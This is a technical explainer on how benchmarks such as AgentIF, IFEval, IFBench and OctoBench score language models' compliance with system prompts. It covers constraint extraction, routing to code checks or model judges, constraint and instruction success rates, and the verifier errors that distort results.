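# Checking whether language models follow their system prompts: code, extraction and model judges

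## What system prompts demand and how compliance is scored

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before a conversation with a language model. The operator, the person or company that deploys the model, writes it. The model should follow these instructions in every answer it gives to users, most of whom never see them.

In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace the system prompt to ChatGPT and list its usual contents as a role, background information, guidelines and an output format. For an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, the operator must also specify which tools it may use and how. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) is a developer's account of training two models partly on software engineering tasks. Without explicit training on such rules, the model earned zero reward on over half of the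 agentic tasks because it had broken the system prompt before its code was graded.

A single verdict on whether a model followed its system prompt is of little use when the prompt contains a dozen rules. Suppose a shop instructs its support model to answer in the customer's language, stay under 150 words, never promise a refund, and look up the order before quoting a delivery date. An answer can satisfy three of these rules and break the fourth. The rules also need different kinds of checking. A program can check the length, but recognizing a promise takes a reader who understands the sentence, and the order lookup appears only in the record of the model's tool calls. Evaluators therefore split the prompt into constraints. A constraint is one requirement on the model's answer or actions, small enough to receive its own verdict. A verifier is whatever issues that verdict, whether a program,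 a second language model or a combination of both.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by giving each constraint *j* a verifier *v<sub>j</sub>*(*x*, *r*), which takes the conversation *x* (including the system prompt) and the answer *r*, and returns a verdict of 1 (satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied). The answer passes only if the product of all the verdicts is 1, so it fails if any verdict is 0.

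A verifier can reject an answer that satisfies the constraint (a false fail) or accept one that breaks it (a false pass). *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a false fail. A prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model complies but puts the sentence in bold. Markdown, a simple formatting language, marks bold with asterisks, so a program that compares the strings finds no match. To catch such cases, the paper adds a looser score, in which the program also checks the answer with any combination of its asterisks, first line and last line removed, and accepts it if any version passes. This can cause false passes, since an answer that runs over a word limit may fall under it once its first line is gone. The looser score raised the share of rules counted as satisfied from 83.6% to 85.4%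 for GPT-4 and from 55.8% to 59.1% for Google's PaLM 2 S.

Small verifier errors compound when a prompt has many constraints. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of good answers on each constraint, and these errors are independent, an answer that satisfies all twelve of a prompt's constraints will pass every check only 78% of the time.

### From short test prompts to real agents

The cake example comes from the paper that introduced IFEval, still the most widely used test of this kind. IFEval has 541 short prompts with rules of 25 types, such as a minimum word count, no commas, or output in JSON. Zhou and colleagues chose rules that a short script could check, and left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard is unclear. They reported accuracy both per rule and per prompt. In 2023 GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the rules but followed every rule in only 76.9% of the prompts.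 Xu and colleagues note that frontier models now score close to the maximum.

SysBench puts its rules in the system message, where operators put theirs, rather than in the user's request as IFEval does. Qin and colleagues took 500 system messages from online logs, had annotators refine them, and gave each one five turns of conversation, with about 2.4 relevant constraints per turn. In 549 of the 2,500 turns, the user asks for something that contradicts the system message, and the model should decline or ignore the request. GPT-4o judged the responses using a checklist that people had written for each turn, and it agreed with human evaluators over 94% of the time. When tested itself, GPT-4o satisfied 87.1% of constraints and got 76.4% of turns entirely right. On average, it got only the first 54.4% of a conversation's five turns right before making a mistake.

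These messages were still fairly short and involved no tools. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the system prompts of 50 working agents. Forty are from GitHub, including the coding assistant Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and 10 are from industrial use. The benchmark has 707 instructions, each consisting of one system prompt and one user query. The average instruction is 1,723 words long, and the longest is 15,630. A model extracted the constraints and people then checked them, giving 8,415 in total, or an average of 11.9 per instruction.

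The system prompts come from real products, but the user queries are less realistic because GPT-4o drafted them and annotators rewrote them. The 707 instructions also share only 50 system prompts, so each prompt's standing rules appear in about fourteen instructions, and the sample of operators' writing is much smaller than the number of instructions.

### Sorting constraints by content and by wording

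Qi and colleagues label every constraint by its content and by how the operator conveys it. Formatting constraints concern the structure or presentation of the output, semantic constraints concern its meaning, completeness and style, and tool constraints concern the tools and resources the model may use. A plain constraint ("vanilla" in the paper) always applies. A conditional constraint applies only when a condition, its trigger, holds for the input or the answer itself. An example-implied constraint is never stated, so the model has to infer it from a sample answer in the prompt. The two labels give nine combinations. The conditional and example-implied tool rules below are made up; the other seven examples follow Qi and colleagues.

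| | Stated plainly | Conditional | Implied by example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formatting** | Put file names in backticks | If the answer uses Markdown, apply the Markdown rules | The sample answers are in JSON, so the new answer should be too |
| **Semantic** | Use language that children can understand | If the answer exceeds 100 words, include the keyword "paper" | The sample answer is in Shakespearean English, so the new one should match its style |
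| **Tool** | Use only built-in Python functions | If the user asks about an order, call the order lookup first | Every sample call writes dates as year-month-day, so new calls should too |

A constraint's content label doesn't determine how it should be checked. A required keyword counts as semantic in this scheme, but a string search can check it. Operators may also write more machine-checkable rules than the label "semantic" implies. *IFHierBench* (2026), a benchmark for rules on nested parts of an answer, cites a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that over 80% of the output constraints in developers' prompts are objectively verifiable, mostly required fields, formats, lengths and keywords.

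About a quarter of AgentIF's instructions also contain rules about other rules, such as which of two constraints takes priority. Qi and colleagues call these meta constraints. Instructions that contain them can't always be treated as lists of separate requirements, because satisfying a meta constraint can mean setting another requirement aside.

### The two success rates

AgentIF reports two numbers. Let *N* be the number of instructions and *C<sub>i</sub>* the number of scored constraints in instruction *i*, and let *c<sub>i,j</sub>* be 1 if the verifier finds constraint *j* of that instruction satisfied and 0 otherwise. The constraint success rate (CSR) and the instruction success rate (ISR) are then

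$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C_i}c_{i,j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ISR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{C_i}c_{i,j}$$

CSR is the share of all scored constraints that the model satisfied. ISR is the share of instructions in which it satisfied every one.

Other benchmarks use the same names but calculate CSR differently. Qin and colleagues compute the share of constraints satisfied within each turn and then average over turns. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents that covers models as recent as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, likewise averages within each task first. Suppose a model satisfies both constraints in one prompt and five of the ten in another. Pooling all twelve constraints gives a CSR of 58%, while averaging the two prompts' rates gives 75%. ISR is 50% either way. Pooling gives more weight to prompts with more constraints, so CSR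 figures from different benchmarks cannot be compared without checking the formulas.

AgentIF leaves a conditional constraint out of both rates when nothing triggers it. Some triggers are in the answer itself, so two models can be scored on different numbers of constraints for the same prompt. For example, a model that doesn't use Markdown isn't scored on the Markdown rules.

Neither rate weights constraints by importance, so a missing backtick lowers either one as much as a call to a forbidden tool. Operators want to know how often nothing went wrong, and ISR comes closer to measuring that. CSR is more useful for identifying which kinds of failures occurred.

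### Why o1-mini's two scores lie so close together

In May 2025, o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, had the highest CSR on AgentIF, at 59.8%. Its ISR was 26.9%. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, had the highest ISR, at 27.2%. These scores are out of date as measures of what models can do, but the relation between CSR and ISR still needs explaining.

If each constraint independently had a 59.8% chance of being met, the probability of meeting all the constraints in an instruction with 11.9 of them would be 0.598<sup>11.9</sup> ≈ 0.0022, giving an ISR of about 0.2%. The actual ISR was about 120 times higher, roughly what one would expect if each instruction had two or three independent constraints.

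Part of the answer must be that the number of scored constraints varies. If half the instructions had 2 constraints and half had 22, the mean would be 12. Models would satisfy every constraint in 36% of the short half and almost none of the long half, for an overall ISR of 18%. The real spread is wide. In slides on the benchmark, Qi and colleagues describe a sharp drop in performance for instructions with more than 40 constraints, and their paper reports a nearly zero ISR for every model on instructions longer than 6,000 words. The figure of 11.9 also includes conditional constraints that no answer triggered, so the number that could fail was lower.

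Failures can also cluster in some prompts. In the extreme case, if every instruction had the same number of constraints, o1-mini could have satisfied all the constraints in 26.9% of instructions and 45% of the constraints in the rest, and the CSR would still be 59.8%. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini received eight stacked rules and followed the one that required JSON, which made it break four others, including a rule that all text be lowercase. In AgentIF, the shared system prompts probably add to this clustering, since a rule that a model cannot handle recurs in every instruction built on the same prompt.

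Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the independence assumption by giving 15 models combinations of 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types and checking every constraint with a program. Vasileva computed the correlation between failures for each pair of constraint types, separately for each model and number of constraints, and the mean was only +0.067. Most of this correlation came from shared features of the output. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

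Yet the pooled results show the same kind of gap as AgentIF. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of them individually and all eight in 5.7% of cases. If constraints were satisfied independently at that average rate, all eight would be satisfied in less than 0.1% of cases. This gap can arise even if each model's own failures are close to independent, because the pool mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones supply most of the answers that satisfy all eight. AgentIF's figure for o1-mini involves a single model, so the gap there has to come from mixing easy and hard prompts, or short and long ones. Distinguishing between these explanations requires results for each instruction, in addition to CSR and ISR.

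The two rates ranked a pair of models from the same experiment in opposite orders. Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4% of constraints but got everything right in only 12.4% of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied fewer constraints, 42.1%, but got everything right in 39.4% of prompts. Gemini's failures were concentrated in fewer prompts, probably because it wrapped its answer in the required tags only 47% of the time. Without tags, the programs read the whole response, including any stray reasoning. An operator who looked only at CSR would pick Llama and get a fully correct response about a third as often.

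The gap between compliance with individual items and compliance with whole tasks narrows as models improve, but small failure rates still compound. On the part of ComplexIF that tests semantic instructions, where 529 of 1,471 tasks include a system prompt, Xu and colleagues found that 14 models from 2025 and 2026 satisfied 90.6% of individual items. With 6.8 items per task, models would satisfy every item in about 51% of tasks if the items were independent. The actual figures ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. To satisfy all of twelve independent constraints 90% of the time, a model would have to satisfy each one 99.1% of the time.

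There are few later results on AgentIF itself. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a CSR of 66.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.5% for GPT-4o, but no ISR. The gap of under eight points is surprisingly small given the difference in capability between the two models. Verifier errors may explain some of the roughly one third of constraints that Claude Opus 4.7 is marked as failing. In Qi and colleagues' protocol, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o does all the judging and extracting, and every false fail it issues lowers the score that even a perfect model could reach.

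## From a system prompt to a list of checkable constraints

Some false fails come from errors in the list of constraints. If the list contains a rule that the operator never wrote, an answer can obey the whole system prompt and still lose a point. An answer can also break a rule without losing a point because the list omits it. AgentIF is a good example of how such a list is made, because Qi and colleagues print most of the prompts they used to produce theirs.

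### AgentIF's procedure

Long system prompts are hard for a model to convert into constraints in one pass, so Qi and colleagues first cut each instruction into blocks that make sense on their own, such as the task description, the tool configuration and the output format. GPT-4o then goes through each block line by line and extracts the smallest possible constraints, skipping text that only describes the input.

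GPT-4o copies the operator's wording wherever it can and labels each constraint as plain, conditional or example-implied. It departs from that wording in two cases. If a rule is meant for only one kind of situation but the operator didn't say so, GPT-4o adds the condition and rewrites the rule in "if, then" form. If the prompt contains a sample answer, GPT-4o states the rule that the sample implies. Both kinds of constraint contain words the operator didn't write, so a reviewer looking for invented requirements should check those constraints first.

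Cutting the text into blocks can separate related details, such as a tool's name and its parameters, so a further pass across the blocks fills in what is missing. The paper gives no prompt for either step, so anyone repeating the procedure has to design both. Qi and colleagues then had eight annotators compare every constraint with the original text, and ran three rounds of sampled review. They don't report how many constraints the annotators changed, so we can't tell how good GPT-4o's lists were before the corrections.

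Next, a model labels the content of each constraint as formatting, semantic or tool. It also splits each conditional constraint into a yes/no question about the trigger and a main constraint. Then comes routing, the decision about which kind of verifier will check the constraint. The routing prompt offers three labels:

- `code`, if simple logic can test the constraint and the text it needs is directly accessible in the answer. This is a code check.
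- `llm_assisted_code`, if a model must first copy out a passage, such as the introduction, before a program can test it. This is an extraction-then-code check.
- `llm`, if the verdict depends on meaning, as with tone, relevance or factual accuracy. This is a model judge.

Finally, GPT-4o writes the checker. For a model judge, the checker is a yes/no question. For an extraction-then-code check, it is an instruction for the extracting model to copy a specified passage from the answer word for word, or return `None` if there isn't one. For a code check, it is a Python function that takes the answer as a string and returns true or false. People review the routes and checkers and correct them where needed.

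Because the function receives only the answer, it can't check whether the assistant replied in the customer's language, although a program can easily compare the languages of two texts. The yes/no question is limited in the same way, because the prompt for it requires a question that someone could answer by reading the response alone. In AgentIF's prompts, only the trigger question may concern the user's input. ComplexIF's verifiers avoid this limit because they receive the conversation as well as the answer.

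### Six rules for a shop assistant

Suppose a shop gives its support assistant five written rules and one sample reply. AgentIF's procedure would turn them into something like this:

| In the system prompt | Labels | Route | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Keep replies under 120 words | Plain, formatting | `code` | A program counts the words in the reply |
| **B.** Open with a summary of at most 25 words | Plain, formatting | `llm_assisted_code` | A model copies out the opening summary and a program counts its words |
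| **C.** Be warm and never blame the customer | Plain, semantic (two records) | `llm` | "Is the tone of the reply warm?" and "Does the reply avoid blaming the customer?" |
| **D.** If the customer asks for a refund, give the form link first | Conditional, semantic | `code` | Trigger: "Does the customer ask for a refund?" If yes, a program looks for the form link in the first sentence |
| **E.** When listing steps, number them | Conditional, formatting | `code` | Trigger: "Does the reply list steps?" If yes, a program looks for lines numbered in sequence |
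| **F.** (No written rule. The sample reply ends with [T-4821]) | Example-implied, formatting | `code` | A program tests whether the reply ends with a bracketed T, a hyphen and digits |

The function for rule A needs two lines:

```python
def check_following(response):
    return len(response.split()) < 120
```

This small example requires decisions that the operator never made. Rule C contains two requirements, so it becomes two records, and the six rules give seven constraints. Rule B could also become two records, one for having a summary and one for its length. A reply with no summary would then fail the first, and someone would have to decide whether the second counts as failed or as not applicable, whereas with a single record the reply fails once. The same reply's CSR changes with these choices.

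Rule D requires a larger decision, because "Give the form link first" might mean that the link should be the first thing in the reply, or only that it should come before any other advice about refunds. The checker in the table requires the link in the first sentence. It would fail a reply that opens with a sentence of sympathy and then gives the link, even though the operator might be happy with that reply.

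### Missing and invented constraints

Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, measured how many criteria a model misses when it first lists them. They took 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared on a public hub run by LangChain, which makes tools for building applications on language models. GPT-4o wrote a list of criteria for each template. For a sample of 20 templates, reviewers added an average of 1.35 missing criteria per list and removed 1.1. The finished lists average about six criteria, so GPT-4o's first drafts missed roughly a fifth of them.

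Two more passes, one to add omitted criteria and one to delete bad ones, left reviewers little to correct. In a sample of 200 templates, they added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2. That is a large improvement for two extra model calls, but I expect it to be smaller on real system prompts, because the median template is 191 tokens long, far shorter than a typical AgentIF instruction. The reviewers also started from a finished list, which makes omissions easier to miss than if they had written their own from scratch.

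Vir and colleagues want criteria for guardrails, which check live answers and trigger a retry when an answer fails. Some of their choices would distort a measurement of compliance. Their last pass deletes criteria that are difficult to validate. That may improve a guardrail, but an evaluator who dropped "be warm" because it is hard to judge would be reporting compliance only with rules that are easy to judge. Vir and colleagues also accept some criteria that the prompt doesn't state. For a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, they count "no repetition" as a good criterion, on the grounds that it can be tied back to the prompt. The developer would probably agree, but a model that repeats itself hasn't disobeyed an instruction.

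Smaller models mostly erred by writing too many criteria. Mistral 7B averaged 14.5 per template and Llama 3 8B averaged 28.2, many of them generic or overlapping. One of Mistral's lists required the response to start with an emoji and each sentence to start with a unique emoji. Fine-tuning reduced the averages to 6.3 and 5.5. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.82 on similarity to the reference lists, against 0.68 for GPT-4o in a single pass. But GPT-4o had produced the reference lists in three passes, so the score measures how well the small models learned to imitate that procedure. The score is also based on the general meaning of the criteria, so it would probably fall only slightly if a word limit that should have been 120 were written as 150.

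A constraint can also be present but have the wrong scope. If the record for rule E loses its condition, every reply without numbered steps fails. If rule B's 25-word limit is applied to the whole reply, almost every reply fails. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, saw errors of this kind in NSVIF, a verifier that converts any instruction into constraints and then checks an answer against them. In one case, GPT-4o dropped the part of a word-count rule that said to ignore certain lines, so the resulting program counted the wrong text. In another, GPT-4.1 added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, so a correct answer failed.

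### Vague words made exact

A program that checks a constraint needs a threshold, and operators often don't give one. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates checks from successive versions of a developer's prompt. When the wording is vague, the system lets GPT-4 write several candidate checks. In the paper's example, "concise" could become a limit of 3 sentences, a limit of 25 words, or a question to a model about whether the response is concise. These checks would give different results on a large share of ordinary answers.

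Earlier versions of a prompt can help here, because developers tend to add instructions after seeing something go wrong. In the paper's running example, a movie recommendation prompt, the third version asks for a concise note and the fourth adds "not exceeding 100 words". A 25-word limit would have rejected most of the notes this developer wanted. However, SPADE also keeps checks for instructions that developers later deleted, because they often cut them to save money while expecting the same behaviour. Such a check may reflect what the developer wants, but it doesn't test compliance with the current prompt.

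Sometimes the version of a rule that code can check has almost nothing to do with the rule itself. Many chatbot prompts forbid discussing anything unrelated to the user's question. For criteria such as "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote programs that searched the answer for phrases like "unrelated", a word that off-topic answers rarely contain.

The damage grows when an evaluator keeps every check that a model proposes. Let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if a person rates answer *i* as good and 0 if bad, and let *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the answer passes every check in a set *F*. SPADE uses two measures:

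$$\mathrm{Coverage}(F)=\frac{\#\{i:\hat y_i=0,\;y_i=0\}}{\#\{i:y_i=0\}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{FFR}(F)=\frac{\#\{i:\hat y_i=0,\;y_i=1\}}{\#\{i:y_i=1\}}$$

Coverage is the share of bad answers that a set of checks catches. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good answers that it rejects. Adding a check can never lower the FFR, and in the worst case the individual rates add up. When Shankar and colleagues kept all the generated checks, the set rejected every good answer, because at least one check rejected every answer. Even after they removed each check that rejected more than 25% of good answers on its own, the 67 checks left for a pipeline that suggests outfits together rejected 88% of the good answers.

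SPADE therefore looks for the smallest set of checks with coverage of at least 60% and an FFR of at most 25%, using about 75 labelled answers per pipeline. This works as a guardrail, but it discards information that an operator needs to measure compliance. In a pipeline that writes onboarding emails, one check out of 24 caught every bad email in the sample, so one version of SPADE kept only that check. The other rules in the prompt would then go unchecked. To measure compliance, an evaluator should keep all the rules and choose the best checker for each.

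### Asking the operator

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that selects a separate checker for each criterion. A model proposes the criteria, and the developer edits them and chooses code or a model judge for each. While the tool generates several checkers per criterion, the developer grades some answers as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checker that agrees best with those grades.

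For product descriptions, EvalGen used 4 checks and caught 73% of the bad answers, while SPADE used 9 and caught 49%. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good answers. For summaries of medical calls, EvalGen used 3 checks and SPADE used 5, and both caught only a third of the bad answers. Human choice made the lists shorter and, in one case, clearly better, but it didn't make the checks reliable.

Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen on a prompt that extracts well-known names from tweets and forbids extracting hashtags. One participant thought this meant a tweet containing #Nike should yield no entry for Nike. Another wanted Nike in the output without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the hash character. The program matched only the second participant's grades. More grading could not have helped the first participant, because every candidate program was based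 on the same interpretation of the rule.

Participants also changed their criteria as they graded. Two began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they required this only of most names. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and argue that people can't fully define their criteria before seeing outputs. I think that is right about how operators discover what they want, but relaxing "all" to "most" after watching a model fail raises the model's score without any change in its behaviour. If an operator decides that a rule was too strict, the fair course is to rewrite it in the system prompt and run the model again.

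Catching the ambiguity before grading would save work. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extract output rules from a prompt and shows them to the prompt's developer. One of its example prompts asks for a word's part of speech and contains the sentence "Return only the part of speech tag". Some models treated this as excluding the full word "noun" but allowing an explanation after the tag. The extracted rule forbids any additional text. A developer who reads that rule can see that the original was unclear and fix it. If nobody reads it, the evaluation will use the extractor's interpretation and penalise models that followed the other one.

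### Rules about other rules

A flat list cannot represent meta constraints, which are constraints about other constraints. Qi and colleagues distinguish three uses. Most meta constraints select one particular constraint for the model to follow. Others add detail to an existing constraint or rank constraints by priority.

The shop's rule B requires every reply to open with a summary, and rule D requires refund replies to give the form link first. Under a strict reading, a refund reply can satisfy both only if the summary contains the link. The operator might add the exception "For refund requests, skip the summary". If the converter adds this as a separate item and leaves rule B unchanged, a reply that follows the prompt will fail rule B. It is better to change rule B's record so that the rule applies only when the customer isn't asking for a refund.

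NSVIF keeps such relations by having a model translate the whole instruction into a logical formula. Let *r* mean that the customer asks for a refund and *s* that the reply lists steps. With the added sentence, the shop's prompt becomes

$$A\wedge C\wedge F\wedge(\lnot r\rightarrow B)\wedge(r\rightarrow D)\wedge(s\rightarrow E)$$

A reply passes if the formula is true. A rule that adds detail can easily be included as another condition, but priorities are harder to include. "Completeness matters more than brevity" permits a reply of 140 words only if no complete reply could have been shorter, which can't be determined from the verdicts on the individual rules. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation doesn't separate hard constraints from soft ones, and that some instructions can't be satisfied.

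Of the three kinds of meta constraint, the models in AgentIF generally did worst on selection. Qi and colleagues suggest that the conflict with the original constraint confuses the models. Conversion errors could produce the same pattern, because if the list still contains a constraint that the operator told the model to set aside, the verifier will fail a response that correctly ignores it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking the failures by hand.

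### Sending a constraint to the wrong verifier

A correctly extracted constraint can still be routed to a verifier that can't check it. Su and colleagues measured extraction and routing separately on 820 instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found every constraint in 734 instructions (90%) but misrouted at least one in 508 (62%). Su and colleagues hadn't expected routing to be the bottleneck. A typical error was to send a rule about a text's topic to code. If a text should be about education, for example, the model might write a program that looks for the word "education", which would pass an essay on any subject that mentions it.

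These instructions were easier to convert than real system prompts, because Su and colleagues composed them from ten known types of constraint, with two to ten constraints each, all for short English writing tasks. But stronger models seem to make far fewer routing errors. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, NSVIF returned 41 wrong verdicts on the same 820 instructions. Su and colleagues traced the cause of each, and none came from misrouting. The 62% figure is therefore a reason to avoid using a small, cheap model for this step, but it is weak evidence of how current frontier models would perform.

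The opposite routing error is sending a model judge a rule that code should check. For rule A, the judge would have to count words, and Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number instead. People don't reliably correct such errors. In the EvalGen study, participants usually kept the type of checker the tool suggested, even in the rare cases where it suggested using a model to count words.

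### Checklists for coding agents

For an agent, the system prompt may be only one source of the rules to convert into checkable constraints. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 217 tasks in Claude Code, Kilo and Droid, three programs that give a model tools for working on a codebase. Rules can come from the system prompt, the user, project files and tool definitions. In 158 of the tasks, the program also inserts reminders, hidden from the user, during the run.

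Ding and colleagues derive their checks from recorded runs as well as from the task materials, because some rules only appear while an agent is working on the task. An agent based on GPT-5.1 attempts each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then reads the records, proposes yes/no checks and merges duplicates, and people and models review the checks together. This gives 7,098 checks, an average of 32.7 per task. Model judges decide every check, so there is no routing step.

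Two annotators independently reviewed a sample of the checks and found that over 95% were clear, grounded in the evidence, and free of conflict or duplication. The faulty checks combined several requirements, relied on unstated rules, required a graded judgement of quality, or did not specify precisely enough when they applied. Faults were concentrated in checks on tool definitions and on files that describe multi-step skills. Checks on system prompts were among the most reliable because the rules were written out explicitly.

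With this many checks, even a fault rate just under 5% could matter a great deal. Suppose 5% of the checks are faulty and an agent that obeys every real rule fails each faulty check half the time. If these failures are independent, the agent would pass all 32.7 checks on only about 44% of tasks. The best ISR in the study was 28.1%, for Claude Opus 4.5, so faulty checks may account for a noticeable part of the gap between that score and 100%. The audit also can't reveal missing checks, since the annotators judged only the checks on the list. A rule that applies only after an unusual action may never have come up in the 16 runs.

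Ding and colleagues keep conflicting rules out of their main benchmark and test them in a separate set of 32 tasks, each with one deliberate conflict. They record which source the model followed without calling either choice correct. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the eight models followed the system prompt in 36% to 60% of cases. An operator who wants a pass or fail verdict in these cases has to state which source takes priority first.

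### One model in every role

GPT-4o drafted AgentIF's user queries, extracted the constraints, chose the routes, wrote the checkers and judged the answers. It was also one of the models tested and came second on CSR, just ahead of Qwen3-32B.

The conversion step could give GPT-4o an advantage, in addition to the risk that a judge favours its own answers. If GPT-4o tends to overlook a rule in a long prompt, it may both leave the rule off the list and break it when answering. Other models would then get no credit for following that rule. GPT-4o will also probably interpret an ambiguous rule the same way when extracting it as when answering. Human review should have removed some of this advantage, but reviewers who start from GPT-4o's list will find it hard to notice what it left out.

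I don't know how large the effect is, and it may well be small. But GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-32B was a tenth of a point, so even a slight advantage could have decided their order. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by building OctoBench's checklists with a model they didn't test. A direct test for AgentIF would be to convert the same 50 system prompts with a model from another developer and see whether the ranking changes.

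## The case for checking by code

A model judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Code checks avoid this bias because a program has no answers of its own. Even if a model wrote the program, the same fixed code checks every model under test.

A program also gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, so a change in score between two runs means the answers changed. It counts exactly, whereas Su and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 estimate a text's length.

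Code can check an agent's actions as well as its words. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 tool-use tasks, runs programs on the log of tool calls after every step. In one sample task, the agent may call one tool only once, and must do so before it calls a second tool. The same method would show whether a shop's AI assistant looked up an order before it replied.

Checking many answers by code can cost much less than having a model judge each one. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts the cost of judging a large evaluation set with leading models at thousands of dollars. It proposes having the model write its judging logic as a short Python program, which then runs locally at no further cost. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) applies this approach to search results. Writing the program costs $0.17 to $0.49 per search topic, and grading the documents with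 it costs nothing.

Checking by code is free, which makes larger experiments affordable. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave each of IFEval's 541 prompts nine variants and tested 46 models, for a total of nearly 250,000 answers to check. The model with the highest score got 95.9% of the original prompts right, but it got all ten versions right for only 78.4% of them.

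Being able to read the checker may matter more to an operator than its price. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) argues that a person or a coding agent can inspect each line of a program and refine it. An operator who disagrees with a verdict can find the line responsible and change it. A model judge can output a reason for its verdict, but the operator has no line of code to correct.

### IFBench's 58 constraint types

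In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark IFBench entirely on code checks. They collected constraints that people had tried with chatbots, wrote others themselves, and kept those that a Python function could easily verify. They attached the resulting 58 types of constraint to 300 prompts based on real chatbot conversations. These include ordinary constraints, such as a word count within a range or a fixed answer template, and puzzles, such as making each sentence a set number of words longer than the last.

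Each function works for many prompts because the details come from the prompt's record. In a sample from EvalScope's *IFBench* documentation, the response must include "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, and three other keywords three, five and seven times. The record contains the constraint type and the five keywords, and the function counts how often each one appears in the response.

New checkers are easy to write, so researchers can replace a benchmark once models have learned it. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval's 25 types of instruction, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the newer IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval.

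Some of the 58 types require more than counting characters. To check that an answer alternates between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, a program has to count syllables, and EvalScope lists a software package for this among its requirements. If the package miscounts a word, every verdict that depends on that word will be wrong, however many times the check is repeated.

### A word limit, written out

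Even a plain word limit contains choices. The shop's rule A says to keep replies under 120 words, and the two-line checker shown earlier splits the reply at spaces and counts the pieces. Here is another reasonable checker for the same rule:

```python
import re

def check_following(response):
    text = re.sub(r"\w+://\S+", " ", response)      # links don't count
    text = re.sub(r"(?m)^#+ .*$", " ", text)        # headings don't count
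    words = re.findall(r"\w+(?:['’-]\w+)*", text)   # "follow-up" is one word
    return len(words) < 120
```

A third option is to count every unbroken run of letters and digits. The three methods treat common parts of a support reply differently:

| Text in the reply | Split at spaces | Runs of letters and digits | Function above |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow-up | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| [T-4821] | 1 | 2 | 1 |
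| ## Your refund (a heading) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| - Print the label (a bullet) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A full link with a three-part domain and a two-part path | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A reply might contain that heading, three bullets, one such link, the ticket number and otherwise plain words. If splitting it at spaces gives 118 words, counting runs gives 120 and the function gives 111, so the reply passes two of the checks and fails the other. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, deletes punctuation and then splits at spaces, which would give 114.

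None of these counts is wrong, because the operator never defined "word". The counting method changes the verdict only for replies near the limit, so an evaluator can run two versions of the checker and report how many verdicts differ. If many differ, the operator should make the rule more precise.

### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval's strict score checks only the unchanged response. Zhou and colleagues added a looser score that allows for asterisks and an extra first or last line, and it applies the same allowances across the whole benchmark. Pyatkin and colleagues report both scores for IFBench, and so does *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models.

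*Jais 2* describes the loose score as tolerating bold text and the omission of "non-essential introductory or concluding phrases". But IFEval's program removes the first line without checking whether it is essential. Removing that line is reasonable for a rule about how an answer must end, but not for a word limit such as rule A, so it would be better to choose the tolerance separately for each constraint.

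The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In CAPITU, Sabiazinho-4, a model specialized in Portuguese, got every constraint right in 87.0% of prompts under both scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86.0% under the strict score and 93.0% under the loose one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 73.5% to 84.0%. Markdown headings explain part of the gap. In 13 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 put a heading before the required first word.

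Whether a heading above the required first word breaks the rule depends on where the reply goes. A person reading it in a chat window would probably accept the heading, but software that reads the first word of the reply would get a hash sign instead.

### When a program rejects a good answer

To find out how often CAPITU's programs were wrong, Bonás and colleagues had a person judge 100 answers without seeing the programs' verdicts. The programs had failed 47 of the answers and passed 53. The annotator disagreed with 8 of the fails and none of the passes.

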